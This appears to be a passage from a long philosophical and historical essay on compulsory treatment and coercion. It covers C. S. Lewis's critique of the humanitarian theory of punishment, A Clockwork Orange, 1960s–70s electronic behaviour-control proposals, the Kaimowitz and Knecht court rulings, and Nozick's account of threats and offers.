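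The fifth step in Lewis's argument is that if crime and disease are the same thing, a government can call any state of mind it dislikes a disease and cure it by force. One school of psychology already regarded religion as a neurosis, so Lewis warned that Christians might one day vanish into "Institutions for the Treatment of the Ideologically Unsound". A government would also need doctors willing to make the diagnosis, as Soviet psychiatrists were from the 1960s, when they diagnosed political dissidents with a form of schizophrenia and confined them in hospitals. In 1952 an English court put the mathematician Alan Turing on probation for homosexual acts, on condition that he took hormones to suppress his sexual desire.

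Rulers can abuse the idea of desert as well. Lewis compares the persecution he fears to Smithfield and Tyburn, where English governments burned and hanged people for their religion. Those governments treated their victims as criminals who deserved to die. Lewis could answer that someone facing punishment can at least protest that he has done nothing wrong, while doctors may treat a patient's protest as a symptom, as the humanoids did with Sledge's.

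In the essay's best-known passage, Lewis suggests that people might be better off under robber barons than under "omnipotent moral busybodies". He argues that a robber baron may eventually have enough money, but people who torment others for their own good have a clear conscience and never stop. This describes Jack Williamson's humanoids very well but fits human doctors less well, because a doctor who wants a patient to be better off has a reason to stop when the treatment makes the patient miserable. The humanoids never have that reason, because they can also operate on people to remove their misery.

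### Does the argument protect a sick man?

Lewis was writing about offenders, whereas Harris has only refused an antibiotic. Much of Lewis's argument gives Harris little support. Nobody disputes that blood poisoning is a disease, doctors already decide what would cure it, and a course of antibiotics normally ends within a few weeks. What Harris deserves cannot limit his treatment, because an antibiotic is not something people deserve for what they have done.

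Two parts of the essay do apply to Harris. The pump would be as compulsory for him as therapy would be for the thief, however kindly the hospital meant it. Lewis also says that curing people against their will, of states they may not regard as disease, puts them on a level with "infants, imbeciles, and domestic animals". Harris agrees that he is ill, so only the part about being cured against his will describes him. But if the hospital started the pump, it would still be treating a competent adult as though he lacked capacity.

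The argument applies more fully to psychiatric patients, because their symptoms may be beliefs or behavior they see nothing wrong with, and because a psychiatrist, like a straightener, can be wrong about what counts as an illness.

Lewis also objects to forcing on people kindnesses that they "had a right to refuse". Harris has that right without having to earn it, but a thief, on Lewis's account, forfeits part of it by stealing. The argument therefore protects an innocent patient more than a guilty one, and perhaps too much. If only desert can justify interfering with someone, it is wrong for doctors to treat a delirious man who resists an injection, or to isolate a person with plague. Lewis would presumably group the delirious man with the children. He would need some other reason for isolating the plague carrier, and a critic could ask whether that reason also covered dangerous criminals.

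### The replies from Australia

Norval Morris and Donald Buckle, a lawyer and a psychiatrist in the new criminology department at the University of Melbourne, made much the same criticism in their reply, *Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1953). They said Lewis had overlooked the victims. In passages that Babbage quotes, they called crime a disease of society, though not of the individual criminal, and observed that nobody minds restricting people who carry an infection.

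Comparing dangerous people to carriers of infection might justify locking them up, but a state would need a further argument before altering their minds. Isolating a carrier protects other people without changing anything inside him. English public health law, for instance, lets a magistrate order an infectious patient's isolation but not his treatment.

Morris and Buckle agreed with Lewis that a white coat does not make anyone less sadistic. They proposed keeping experts "on tap and yet not on top". The courts would have the final say, the experts would answer to them, and the criminal could always appeal. They also denied that desert explains how civilised countries sentence people. Christianity Today's *Review of Current Religious Thought* quotes their examples of child delinquents, habitual criminals and offenders on probation, none of whom are given a punishment matched to what they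 deserve. In their view, a scale of deserved punishments covers only the criminal and his present victim, and leaves out everyone he might harm later.

J. J. C. Smart, a philosopher at the University of Adelaide, joined the debate in 1954 with an article in the law journal *Res Judicatae*. He thought Lewis had confused two kinds of question. "Ought I to return this book?" is a question about one act, and we answer it by applying an existing rule. "Is promise-making a good institution?" is a question about the rule itself, and Smart held that we can answer it only by considering the rule's usefulness to society. *An Approach to the Problems of Punishment* (1958) makes a similar distinction, arguing that utilitarians best explain why a society should have punishment at all, while retributivists best explain why it may punish a particular person.

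Smart's distinction would help Harris up to a point. A hospital might judge that letting lucid patients refuse treatment does good overall, and make that a rule. Harris's doctor would then follow the rule without judging whether this particular refusal was useful. But the rule would be no more secure than Mill's defence of refusal, since both depend on usefulness.

In *On Punishment* (1954), his answer to his critics, Lewis gives Smart a choice. Either there are things a community must not do however happy they would make people, in which case usefulness is not the final standard, or frame-ups and witch-hunts are acceptable whenever they are useful enough. A utilitarian could reply that a rule allowing frame-ups could never be useful, because people would live in terror under it. That reply works if everyone knows about the rule, but less well if the officials can keep a secret, like the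 Machines in Isaac Asimov's story. Lewis does not prove his own view either, but says that if it all comes down to preference, he would rather humanity lasted a few centuries with freedom and dignity than millions of millennia without them.

He was more conciliatory towards the criminologists. He admitted that he had said too little about protecting the public and agreed that courts should not try children as adults. To explain what desert contributes, he compared punishment with shopping. Someone who pockets a packet of cigarettes in a shop is stealing unless he pays for it. The payment may be the least interesting part of the event, but it makes the rest legitimate. Similarly, he argued, the state may protect the public and improve the criminal as much as it likes, provided the criminal has first done something to deserve losing his liberty.

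Lewis did not concede the point about the courts. Morris and Buckle were relying on judges trained in a tradition of rights and responsibility, and Lewis doubted that this tradition would survive in courts that put therapy ahead of desert every day.

### Limits without desert

Suppose two men each have a 30 per cent chance of assaulting someone in the next year. One has already committed an assault, and the other has never broken a law. If the state may restrict people in proportion to the danger they pose, it should treat the two men alike and hold both for as long as the forecast stays at 30 per cent. Most people would find this wrong. Lewis can explain why, because on his view the second man has done nothing to deserve being held, and the first man deserves to be held only for a limited time.

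Limits on treatment need not depend on what a person deserves. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in these years that the state should leave people alone until they choose to break a published law, so that they can plan their lives and avoid its interference. This protects people who have broken no law. A right over one's own body and mind can protect someone who is confined, who may lose his freedom of movement for a time and still keep the right to refuse drugs or surgery that would change him. Proportionality can then rule out needlessly harsh measures within the limits set by these rights. It is weak by itself because the treatment it allows depends on how dangerous the person is predicted to be.

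Norval Morris later moved some way towards Lewis's view. *Desert and Punishment* describes a proposal from the 1980s in which he and Marc Miller made desert the upper limit of a sentence. They thought nobody could say exactly which punishment was just, only that some were "not unjust", and that a judge could consider dangerousness within that range. In *The Errors of Retributivism*, Bagaric and Amarasekara (2000) opposed Lewis's side but acknowledged that retributivism had been the leading theory of punishment in the West for decades.

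Lewis's own position has a gap, however. Once a man deserves to lose his liberty, Lewis tells the criminologists, "After that, as you please." What a criminal deserves can limit how much he suffers, but it does not obviously determine which parts of him the state may alter. A murderer who deserves many years in prison might get a cure that takes two weeks, well within that limit.

### Alex and the chaplain

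Anthony Burgess wrote about such a murderer in the novel *A Clockwork Orange* (1962). Alex, a teenage gang leader, commits rapes and robberies and finally kills an old woman. Two years into a fourteen-year sentence, he hears of a new treatment, Ludovico's Technique, that gets people out of prison quickly. He is eager to have it. The government wants to empty its prisons and picks him as the first subject.

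Before each session the staff give Alex an injection. When he asks whether it contains vitamins, a doctor says it is something like that. They strap him into a chair, clip his eyelids open and show him films of beatings, rape and torture while the drug makes him violently sick. After enough sessions the thought of violence makes him sick without the drug. The films are set to music, so he can no longer bear Beethoven, whom he loves, either. At a public demonstration an actor insults and hurts him, and he licks the man's shoe to make the nausea stop.

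Alex wants the treatment, but his consent is poorly informed, because nobody tells him what the drug is for or mentions the music. When he begs the doctors to stop the films, they carry on. During the demonstration he asks what is to become of him, and a member of the audience replies that he has no cause to complain, because he chose this and must take whatever follows. This reasoning treats agreement to one thing as agreement to everything that comes after it, as the humanoids do with Sledge's "I do".

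The prison chaplain objects for a different reason, telling Alex before the treatment that goodness is something a person chooses and that a man who cannot choose is no longer a man. Afterwards he protests that Alex behaves well only out of fear of pain, and that although Alex has stopped doing wrong, he can no longer make a moral choice. Dr Brodsky, who runs the treatment, answers that motives and higher ethics do not concern him and that he only wants to reduce crime.

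The chaplain is right that the technique has not made Alex good. Alex still wants to hit the actor but cannot. But the state had no duty to make him good, and a woman he would otherwise have attacked has little reason to care about his motives. Prison also stops a man from choosing to rob people, and few chaplains object to prison. If Burgess's case against the technique rested only on the value of free choice, Brodsky would have a fair reply.

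Unlike prison bars, the technique still restrains Alex after his release. His former victims beat him, and he cannot defend himself, because the conditioning does not distinguish between attack and self-defence. One of the men he has wronged locks him in a room and plays music, which now sickens him, until he jumps out of the window. A man who has finished a prison sentence can still defend himself and listen to music. Nor does the conditioning respond to reasons, since nausea stops Alex from acting violently whatever he comes to think about violence.

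The chaplain considers one argument on the other side, that a man who chooses to give up the power of moral choice has perhaps, in a way, chosen the good. This might apply to someone who understood the technique and wanted it because he was afraid of what he would do, as Ulysses was, but Alex only wanted to get out of prison. In the last chapter, which American editions left out until the 1980s, the doctors have reversed the conditioning and Alex, at eighteen, grows bored with violence without being made to. The chapter shows the kind of change the chaplain hoped for, though one fictional boy proves nothing about real offenders. Philosophers have since used Alex as a test case in arguments over whether to improve people's morals with drugs or implants.

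### Reasoning with people and managing them

P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, from the same year, gives a more general account of what Brodsky's attitude leaves out. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, observes that someone who treads on his hand by accident while trying to help him may hurt him as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but he will resent only the second person. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness respond to the good or ill will that people show each other. Strawson calls these reactive attitudes, and people who have them towards each other are participants in a relationship.

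Excuses affect these feelings in two ways. "He didn't know" or "he was pushed" is a reason not to resent this act, but the injured person can still see the other man as an ordinary responsible adult. "He's only a child" or "he's a hopeless schizophrenic" is a reason to stop expecting ordinary goodwill from him at all. People then tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and see him as someone to manage, cure or train. They may pity, fear or even in some ways love him, but they cannot resent or forgive him. Strawson says they may talk and even negotiate with him, but cannot reason with him.

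This matters for refusal, because a refusal is normally part of a conversation. If Harris refuses the antibiotic and his doctor sees him as a participant, she asks why, argues with him and in the end may have to accept his answer. If she takes the objective attitude, she treats his refusal as one more fact about him, like his temperature, and works out how to get round it. She could still be gentle and even fond of him, as the humanoids' nurses are, and he could recognise her kindness while seeing that nothing he said would count.

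Strawson thinks the objective attitude is sometimes appropriate. It is the civilised way to deal with someone who is severely deranged, and people also use it on ordinary adults as a rest from the strain of involvement. He doubts only that human beings could keep it up towards everyone. Doctors use something like it all the time when they study a liver or a blood count, and this doesn't insult the patient if they then ask him what he wants.

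He also describes a mixed case that suggests a test for when treatment is respectful. A psychoanalyst partly suspends blame and resentment towards her patient, but her work aims to make this suspension unnecessary. Treating a delirious Harris would pass the test, since the drug should restore his ability to argue with his doctors. Ludovico's Technique fails it because Brodsky doesn't care what Alex will think afterwards. The test is harder to apply to a lucid patient who will die without treatment, because he can already argue, and ignoring his objections may be the only way to keep him alive and able to argue.

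Strawson mostly describes how people feel and does not prove that a doctor wrongs a competent adult by managing him. He does explain why the idea of treating all offenders this way alarms people. He thinks it would be hard to maintain the division between offenders and everyone else, so the treatment would spread to all mankind. He adds that only the powerful could put the idea into practice. Lewis had reached a similar conclusion from the idea of desert.

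### Herbert Morris's therapy society

Herbert Morris, an American philosopher unrelated to the Melbourne criminologist, tried to turn this alarm into a claim about rights. "Persons and Punishment" (1968) compares two imaginary societies. In the first, laws forbid acts like violence and fraud, and everyone benefits as long as everyone shows restraint. A person who breaks a law benefits from other people's restraint without showing any himself, and punishment takes away that unfair advantage. Because the laws are public, each person has a good deal of control over whether the state punishes him.

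In the second society, people regard every harmful act as a symptom. A theft is something that happens to the thief, rather like a seizure, and officials respond with therapy. Morris argues that because therapy is meant to help the patient, officials would have no reason to wait until he had done anything, and the earlier they started the better. They would not need to match the treatment to the act. They would also worry less about treating the wrong person than courts do about convicting the innocent, because they would see treatment as a benefit. A ban on cruel punishment would offer little protection, since painful procedures would count as medicine.

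Morris concludes that people have a right to punishment. *The right to punishment*, a set of class notes by Michael Green at Pomona College, explains that Morris derives this right from a more basic right to be treated as a person, which he thinks nobody can lose or give away. Treating someone as a person means responding to what he has chosen. Punishment does this, though harshly, while the therapy society doesn't respond to people's choices at all.

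In the notes, Green raises two good difficulties for Morris. First, every society already attributes some behaviour to illness, so a society that attributed all crime to illness would only be extending that category, and it could still hold people responsible for everything else. Morris might reply that people who cannot take the blame for their bad acts will find it hard to claim credit for their good ones. Second, young children and some mentally ill people cannot make the choices Morris has in mind, so if being a person depends on choosing, they seem to fall outside the right he defends. Green suggests that treating them as persons might mean caring for them instead.

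Morris's comparison is also a little unfair. He sets a society with just laws against one where nobody can turn the therapist away. Hospitals offer therapy to millions of people who are free to decline it, and they respect the choice of those who decline without punishing them. The therapy society is wrong because it gives its members no say, and it could correct that without giving up its therapists. It would still have to deal with a dangerous man who refused therapy, and for that it would probably need judges and a limit on how long it could hold him.

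Thirteen years later Morris published "A Paternalistic Theory of Punishment", in which punishment is meant to benefit the wrongdoer. According to other Pomona College notes, this looks, at least on the surface, like the theory Lewis attacked. Morris's model is a parent who punishes a child so that the child will understand what it has done. But Morris insists that wrongdoers must reach that understanding through their own reflection, which leaves them free to reject the lesson and rules out conditioning them to accept it.

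## 1964 to 1974: the first electronic correction of behaviour and the first court rulings

While Herbert Morris was imagining his therapy society, the Harvard psychologist Ralph Schwitzgebel was testing equipment that it might have used, with help from his twin brother Robert. Ralph worked with parolees, psychiatric patients and young people in trouble from an empty shop in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He later said he got the idea from taking dates to see *West Side Story*, in which the heroine's warning about a gang fight comes too late. If the hero had worn a transmitter, someone could have found him and sent him a signal.

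### Praise and warnings by radio

In *Issues in the Use of an Electronic Rehabilitation System with Chronic Recidivists* (1969), Schwitzgebel describes a tracking device worn as two boxes, each six by three by one inches and together weighing about two pounds. Relay stations picked up the wearer's signal and sent it to a base station with a code for his location. The prototype covered a few city blocks and the inside of one large building.

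Schwitzgebel wanted to reward people as well as track them. If a parolee with a poor work record arrived at work on time, his parole officer could send a tone that meant "You're doing well", or that he had earned a bonus. If the parolee was in a high-crime area at two in the morning, another tone would remind him to go home. The parolee could also signal to his therapist when he wanted encouragement. Robert moved to California and built a version into a belt, which exchanged tactile signals with the base.

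Sixteen volunteers let the researchers monitor them continuously by transmitter, by pager or by having someone accompany them. They ranged from a man with over a hundred arrests to a businessman with no record. They got nothing for taking part and could stop whenever they liked. Seven lasted five days, four lasted ten, and two lasted more than thirty-five, including one who lasted 167. Schwitzgebel concluded that most of them had not adapted readily, but that cooperative people might wear the equipment for long periods "with the addition of incentives or legal constraints". The volunteers' consent was about as free as consent can be, and adding incentives or legal constraints would make it less free.

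The main incentive would be release from prison. The inmates and parolees he interviewed all preferred the transmitter to a cell, and he thought they should at least have the choice. A parolee who found the equipment too burdensome could return to prison without extra penalty. He expected few to do so, and therefore argued that the system would extend parolees' rights.

This is a good argument for a man who would otherwise stay in prison, but it fails for one whom the parole board would have released anyway, because he gains nothing and has to wear a transmitter. Worse, as Schwitzgebel foresaw, officials might lock people up for minor violations in order to release them under surveillance. He suggested quotas and wanted two independent organisations to agree on each parolee. He also wrote that it was essential to prevent "volunteering" under duress, but did not explain how to do so when the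 alternative was prison.

The sociologist Bernard Beck, whose reply appeared with the paper, asked what confidence anyone could have that officials would follow these rules. He observed in *Commentary* that pilot projects nearly always work because the staff are keen and everybody is watching, and asked what would happen once the agencies were understaffed and the work had become routine. Schwitzgebel answered that his own confidence was "None" and proposed periodic reviews, like those for a broadcasting licence, in which the operators would have to show that the system still helped people.

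An editor at the journal *Federal Probation* turned down one of Schwitzgebel's manuscripts and wrote that the system would turn parolees into automatons. He added that perhaps children should have electronic devices too, so that they could press a "mother" button instead of developing a conscience. The joke is a little unfair, since the warning tone gives a parolee a reason to go home but he can still ignore it.

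### Paddy and the computer

José Delgado, a physiologist at Yale, built a system that worked without anyone at the base station and left no decisions to its subject. He had developed the "stimoceiver", a small radio unit connected to electrodes in the brain, which could transmit the brain's electrical activity and deliver stimulation. In *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), he reports an experiment on Paddy, a chimpanzee who was free to move around her cage.

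Electrodes in Paddy's amygdalae, two structures deep in the brain that are involved in emotion, picked up short bursts of waves called spindles. They normally appeared several times a minute and lasted about a second. Each time a computer in the next room detected one, it sent a radio signal that stimulated another part of her brain, where stimulation was known to be unpleasant. After about two hours, the spindles had fallen to half their usual number. Six days later, with daily two-hour sessions, they were down to 1 per cent of that number. Two weeks after Delgado disconnected the computer, Paddy's brain activity and behaviour were back to normal.

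This was an early closed-loop device, one that measures a bodily signal and adjusts its treatment in response. Delgado repeated the experiment several times with similar results, and because the spindles returned to normal, it is unlikely that they had faded for some other reason. He concluded that a brain could learn automatically, "without conscious participation".

Paddy was healthy, however, and the spindles were not a symptom of illness. As they disappeared, she became quieter, less attentive and less motivated, although she still made no errors on tests of sight and smell. The computer measured whether it was suppressing the spindles, but not whether this was good for her. Delgado hoped that a similar system would detect the start of an epileptic seizure and block it, and doctors now use implanted stimulators that do this. A patient with epilepsy would have a good reason to consent,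 but would still need to know what else the treatment might suppress.

In 1970 the *New York Times Magazine* put Delgado on its cover as the prophet of a new "psychocivilized society" (Horgan, 2005, *The Forgotten Era of Brain Chips*). Delgado thought it quite unlikely that anyone would use the technology to control people against their will. He also rejected the idea of an inviolable inner self that society invades, which would make such control seem less objectionable. He argued that a person's memories, words and habits all come from outside, through parents, teachers and culture, over which a baby has no control.

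Delgado may be right about where a personality comes from, but that would not give anyone the right to change it. Harris learned English from other people, but when he refuses the antibiotic in English, the refusal is still his. Parents shape a child who has no settled views yet, and they usually expect him to argue with them later. Stimulating an adult's brain against his will overrides views he already has.

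### The burglar who forgets

In 1972 the criminologists Barton Ingraham and Gerald Smith combined the two ideas in "The Use of Electronics in the Observation and Control of Human Behavior and Its Possible Use in Rehabilitation and Parole". They proposed to monitor parolees around the clock and to intervene, electronically or physically, to control selected kinds of behaviour. Heath (1974) quotes their main example in *Genocide of the Mind*, an attack on such schemes in the radical magazine *Science for the People*.

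Ingraham and Smith imagined a parolee with a record of burglaries going to a downtown shopping district. Sensors on his body show that he is breathing faster, his muscles are tense and his adrenalin is rising. It was a safe guess, they thought, that "he was up to no good". A computer would weigh the probabilities and alert the police or his parole officer. If he had an implant, the computer could instead send a signal to his brain that would make him forget or abandon his plan.

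The guess is much less safe than it looks. Suppose the man goes downtown 200 times a year and means to burgle a shop on two of those trips. Suppose also that the sensors raise an alarm on 90 per cent of the burglary trips and on only 10 per cent of the innocent ones, when he is late for an interview, say, or has just seen his former wife. The chance that an alarm is correct is then:

P(burglary | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08

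These figures are invented and make favourable assumptions about the sensors, but eleven in twelve alarms would still be false. A policeman called by the computer can see whether the man is carrying a crowbar. If the computer stimulates the man's brain instead, no burglary follows whether or not he was planning one, so the operators never find out how often they are wrong. The man cannot tell them either if he has forgotten what he was doing. Delgado had needed only to recognise a brain wave, but nobody knew of a brain signal that indicated an intention to commit burglary, or of a place to stimulate that would erase only that intention.

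According to Heath, Smith called electronic control "the cheapest and most effective way" to fix a prison system that cost a great deal and changed few people. Smith also thought it would have "tremendous humanitarian value", although he gave the individual offender the lowest priority. His complaint about prisons was fair, and a parolee might well prefer the implant to ten more years inside. But once the implant was in, the parolee would have very little to agree to or refuse, and he could not ignore it as he could have ignored the tone from Schwitzgebel's equipment.

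Heath objected that parolees would have to "consent" to get out of prison. He also thought such schemes blamed crime on the offender's brain and ignored poverty and racism. He expected governments to try them first on prisoners, children and mental patients, and later on political dissenters. His point about consent is strong, but his account of the technology is less reliable. He says a remote expert would control the thoughts of Schwitzgebel's parolees, whereas the system Schwitzgebel described sent them tones.

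### A consent that goes wrong

Michael Crichton's novel *The Terminal Man* appeared the same year. Harry Benson, a computer scientist, has a form of epilepsy that makes him attack people during seizures. He agrees to an operation in which surgeons put electrodes in his brain and connect them to a small computer under his skin. When the computer detects a seizure coming, it stimulates his brain to stop it. His psychiatrist, Janet Ross, opposes the operation, partly because Benson already has delusions that machines are taking over the world.

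The implant works at first, but the stimulation is pleasant, so Benson's brain learns to start seizures to get more of it. The stimulations become more and more frequent until they no longer prevent the attacks. By then Benson has left the hospital, and he kills someone.

Crichton's novel reverses Delgado's experiment. Paddy's brain produced fewer spindles because unpleasant stimulation followed each one, so a brain might well produce more seizures if pleasure followed them, though the novel is not evidence that this would happen to a real patient. It does show why it is difficult to consent to a device that a brain can learn from. Benson agreed to have his seizures stopped, but his doctors could not have told him about the most important risk because they had not thought of it.

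### John Doe signs a form

Real surgeons were by then proposing to treat violence with psychosurgery, which means operating on the brain to change someone's emotions or behaviour. In July 1973 three judges of the Wayne County Circuit Court in Detroit decided *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan*. Law Quadrangle, the University of Michigan law school's magazine, calls it the first court case on the propriety of psychosurgery.

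The patient, whom the court called John Doe, had been in Ionia State Hospital since 1955. The state had charged him with murdering and raping a student nurse but never tried him, and instead committed him as a "criminal sexual psychopath" under a law that Michigan repealed in 1968. In 1972 two doctors at the Lafayette Clinic, Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb, got state money for an experiment on 24 such men. They planned to compare surgery on the amygdala with a drug that suppresses male hormones, to find out whether either could control aggression. Doe was the only suitable patient they found for the surgery.

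That October, Doe signed a form consenting to have surgeons put fine wires into his brain to look for abnormal activity. According to the form, they would also pass weak currents through the wires, which might make him want to commit a violent or sexual act, and enough people would be there to control him. If they found an abnormal area, they would destroy it if it was small, or cut it out if it was larger and they thought they could do so without side effects. The listed risks included paralysis, trouble with speech and thinking, and possibly death. His parents signed too, although they later testified that they had agreed only to the wires. One committee approved the science, and another, made up of a law professor, a priest and an accountant, approved his consent.

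About a week before the operation, a legal aid lawyer named Gabe Kaimowitz heard about it and told the *Detroit Free Press*. He then sued on Doe's behalf. The state cut off funding and the doctors dropped the experiment, but the judges continued the case because someone might start it again. In March they ruled that Doe's detention was unconstitutional and ordered his release. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Brain on Trial*, he did not feel ready to leave at once and continued treatment at another hospital.

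### Competent, knowing and voluntary

The Wayne County Circuit Court required Doe's consent to be competent, knowing and voluntary. The judges took these three tests from the Nuremberg Code, the rules on human experiments that an American tribunal wrote after trying Nazi doctors. They held that no involuntarily detained mental patient could meet these tests for experimental psychosurgery.

On competence, the judges accepted that such a patient might be intelligent enough to understand the operation. But staff at Ionia had made nearly every decision for Doe for 17 years, and he testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask what he preferred. The judges thought life in an institution weakened both a person's ability to make this kind of decision and his sense that his body and mind were worth protecting.

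This is plausible, but it is a judgment about a whole class of people, and the modern test of capacity concerns one person making one decision. The court also said that detained patients could consent to accepted brain operations, such as removing a tumour, which they could not do if detention had destroyed their capacity. In effect, the judges required more capacity when an operation was dangerous, irreversible and unlikely to help.

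The judges found that doctors knew so little about this surgery that knowing consent was "literally impossible". Witnesses agreed that the surgery could not guarantee that a violent person would be safe to release. It could dull emotions and damage memory, and it sometimes made rage worse. Even Vernon Mark, a leading psychosurgeon, had told Rodin that he had no ethical right to operate on the amygdala of patients without epilepsy.

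The finding would rule out too much, however, because by the same reasoning free people could not consent to be the first to try a treatment, when little is known about its effects. A patient can know that the result is uncertain and still consent. The risks Doe faced were a good reason to stop the experiment, whether or not he understood them.

The third test matters most for detained people. Doe wanted to get out, and the staff who wanted his cooperation had power over his release. They also decided whether he could have a lamp in his room or go on a picnic with his family. He said he had consented partly to show the doctors that he was cooperative. The judges called this an "inherently coercive atmosphere", even if nobody pressured him directly.

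Andrew Watson, a psychiatrist who testified, was more careful. He preferred to speak of pressure to agree, because the word "coercion" suggested that somebody had done this deliberately. He was right that no one had threatened Doe, though a well-founded fear of the staff can also invalidate consent. The hospital was also withholding Doe's freedom, to which the court had found he was already entitled. If he agreed to surgery to get it, he was accepting an operation in exchange for something the state owed him.

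The defence pointed out that thirteen other men at Ionia had written to say they did not want the surgery, and argued that this showed detained patients could choose freely. The judges replied that no one had shown that the doctors ever asked these men. This is a fair answer, although the letters do show that some men at Ionia could still say no. They cannot show that a man who said yes did so freely, because all the pressure was to agree.

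The judges also relied on the United States Constitution. They reasoned that because the First Amendment protects people's right to express ideas, it must also protect the ability to have them, which the surgery might damage. They added that a right to privacy covers the mind. *The Devil's Advocate*, a critical commentary on the case, called this constitutional basis virtually unprecedented. Strangely, rights that normally protect a person from the state here stopped him from agreeing to surgery.

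### Did the ruling protect Doe?

Some evidence comes from Doe himself. In January 1973, while he was waiting for the wires, a member of the committee that had approved his consent asked him whether he would want the surgery if he were free. He said yes, if tests showed it would help. Asked whether it was a way to get out, he said it was not, but that it would be a step towards release. After he was released, he withdrew his consent completely.

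The Wayne County Circuit Court invited readers to compare his answers, and they suggest that detention had influenced him. But he had also heard one expert after another describe at trial what the surgery could do to people. That testimony might have changed his mind even if he had still been locked up. It is also not irrational to want a risky treatment more when the alternative is to spend your life in hospital.

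A detained man might be tormented by his rages, know the risks and want the operation even if he were free. The ruling would still bar him from having it, on the ground that no one can reliably tell him apart from men who only want to please their doctors. He loses little if the treatment is as poor as this one, but a great deal if it is good, because the rule that protects him from his hospital also keeps him ill there. The judges allowed for this by saying that detained patients might consent once the surgery was no longer experimental and there were proper reviews. Until then, other people would have to try it first, and free volunteers might differ from detained patients in ways that matter.

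Patients who were not detained soon faced a similar problem. In *Aden v. Younger*, a California case, a woman called Betty Roe wanted psychosurgery, and she and her doctor challenged new state rules. LexPlug's *Aden v. Younger Case Brief* explains that the rules also covered voluntary patients and required doctors to describe the risks to a "responsible relative", so a patient who had hidden her illness from her family would have to give up her privacy to get the treatment she wanted.

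A court could protect people like Doe and still let them choose. It could first decide whether the hospital may hold the patient at all, and then have someone with no say over his release or privileges ask him what he wants. In 1965, the law professor Paul Freund had proposed a version of this for prisons, arguing that no experiment should carry a promise of parole. These steps would have been enough for Doe, who said no once he was free. They would work less well for a dangerous man who is lawfully detained, because any treatment that made him less dangerous would also bring his release nearer, whoever asked for his consent. In his case, a ban on irreversible experiments is easier to defend than a ban on treatments he can stop.

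### The right to say stop

Five months later a federal court of appeals, the Eighth Circuit, dealt with a treatment of that kind in *Knecht v. Gillman* (1973). Two men in Iowa state custody, Gary Knecht and Ronald Stevenson, complained that staff at a secure medical facility had injected them with apomorphine without their consent. The drug causes vomiting, which could last from fifteen minutes to an hour. Staff gave it to inmates for swearing, lying, failing to get up and other breaches of the rules. Some inmates had signed a consent form at the start, but staff did not let them withdraw their consent.

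The officials argued that this was aversion therapy, the kind of treatment Alex gets in *A Clockwork Orange*, so the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment did not apply. C. S. Lewis had predicted that officials would reason like this. *Aversion Therapy and the Involuntarily Confined* (Cunningham, 1974) quotes a law professor's similar complaint that the therapeutic approach "knows no bounds". The judges held that calling it treatment did not exempt it from the ban, and that making someone vomit for a minor offence was cruel and unusual unless the person had knowingly agreed to it.

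The Eighth Circuit allowed the drug to be used only with the inmate's written consent. The consent form had to explain the purpose and risks and tell him that he could withdraw at any time by telling any member of staff. A doctor had to authorise every injection. A member of the professional staff also had to have witnessed the misbehaviour, because the facility had previously acted on reports from other inmates.

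The Iowa inmates were as confined as Doe had been, so they faced much of the same pressure to sign, but the appeal judges let them consent. One reason to treat the cases differently is that nausea passes and an inmate who regrets agreeing can refuse the next injection, whereas a surgeon cannot put back what he has removed. Although the right to withdraw does not make the original consent free, it limits the harm that consent given under pressure can do, provided that an inmate is not afraid to use it.

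Ingraham and Smith's implant could not have met these conditions. The computer would act on the man's pulse or breathing rate without a professional observing his behaviour, and no doctor would authorise each stimulation. It is also unclear whom he would tell if he wanted it to stop, and he might have forgotten that he had any reason to object.

In 1974 staff of the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights, under Senator Sam Ervin, published *Individual Rights and the Federal Role in Behavior Modification*, a 651-page report that reprinted the *Kaimowitz* opinion. They found that interest in methods of predicting and controlling individual behaviour was growing, and that the federal government was heavily involved. Several departments were funding such research or taking part in it without effective rules or reviews. The Law Enforcement Assistance Administration, a major source of the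 money, had already stopped funding some of these programmes, but its ban did not apply to other federal agencies or to the states.

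## 1969 to 2013: defining coercion and measuring it in patients

The judges in *Kaimowitz* called John Doe's hospital inherently coercive but did not define coercion. The American philosopher Robert Nozick had tried to define it in his 1969 article "Coercion", and most philosophers writing on the subject since have started from it. Psychiatrists later used philosophers' definitions to classify the kinds of pressure they put on patients. From the 1990s, researchers also asked patients how coerced they felt, and ran trials to find out whether compulsion kept patients out of hospital.

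### Threats and offers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of Nozick's conditions. To coerce someone out of doing something, a person must credibly claim that he will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive than not doing it. He must be trying to stop them, and they must hold back at least partly to avoid the consequence. A robber who says he will hurt a woman if she keeps her purse has coerced her if she hands it over out of fear, but has only attempted coercion if she walks away.

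Nozick's definition leaves out direct force, so Harris's pump would compel Harris but not coerce him. Some philosophers think the definition is too narrow, because police officers and prison guards use threats and force together for the same purpose. But the distinction is useful in a hospital, because a patient who says yes under threat can be mistaken for one who consents.

A travel agent who says "pay, or you get no holiday" uses much the same words as the robber. To tell them apart, Nozick compared what happens to someone who refuses with a baseline, which is what would normally happen without the proposal. The proposal is a threat if refusing would leave the person worse off than at the baseline, and an offer otherwise. The robber is threatening the woman, because she would normally keep her purse and come to no harm. The travel agent is making an offer, because the customer would not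 normally get a free holiday.

A proposal can also combine a reward with a penalty. Suppose a nurse tells a patient that he will get a day out if he takes a drug and a week alone in a locked room if he refuses. This is a threat despite the day out, because refusing would leave him worse off than if the nurse had said nothing.

Nozick also called the baseline the "expected" course of events, which can mean either what will probably happen or what ought to happen. His best-known example is a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one morning promises not to if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, since the slave would have been beaten anyway, but a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen, because nobody should beat him at all. Nozick resolved this by using whichever baseline the person prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten,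 so the owner is threatening him.

### Treatment or detention

Suppose a man called Porter has served two years of a six-year sentence for a serious assault. He is guilty and the sentence is fair. An official tells him he can go home tomorrow if he agrees to a monthly injection that reduces aggression. Otherwise he will serve the remaining four years.

If Porter refuses, he stays in prison, as he expected and as he deserves. R equals B on either baseline, so the official has made him an offer. Under Nozick's definition, Porter is not coerced, however much he dreads another four years in prison.

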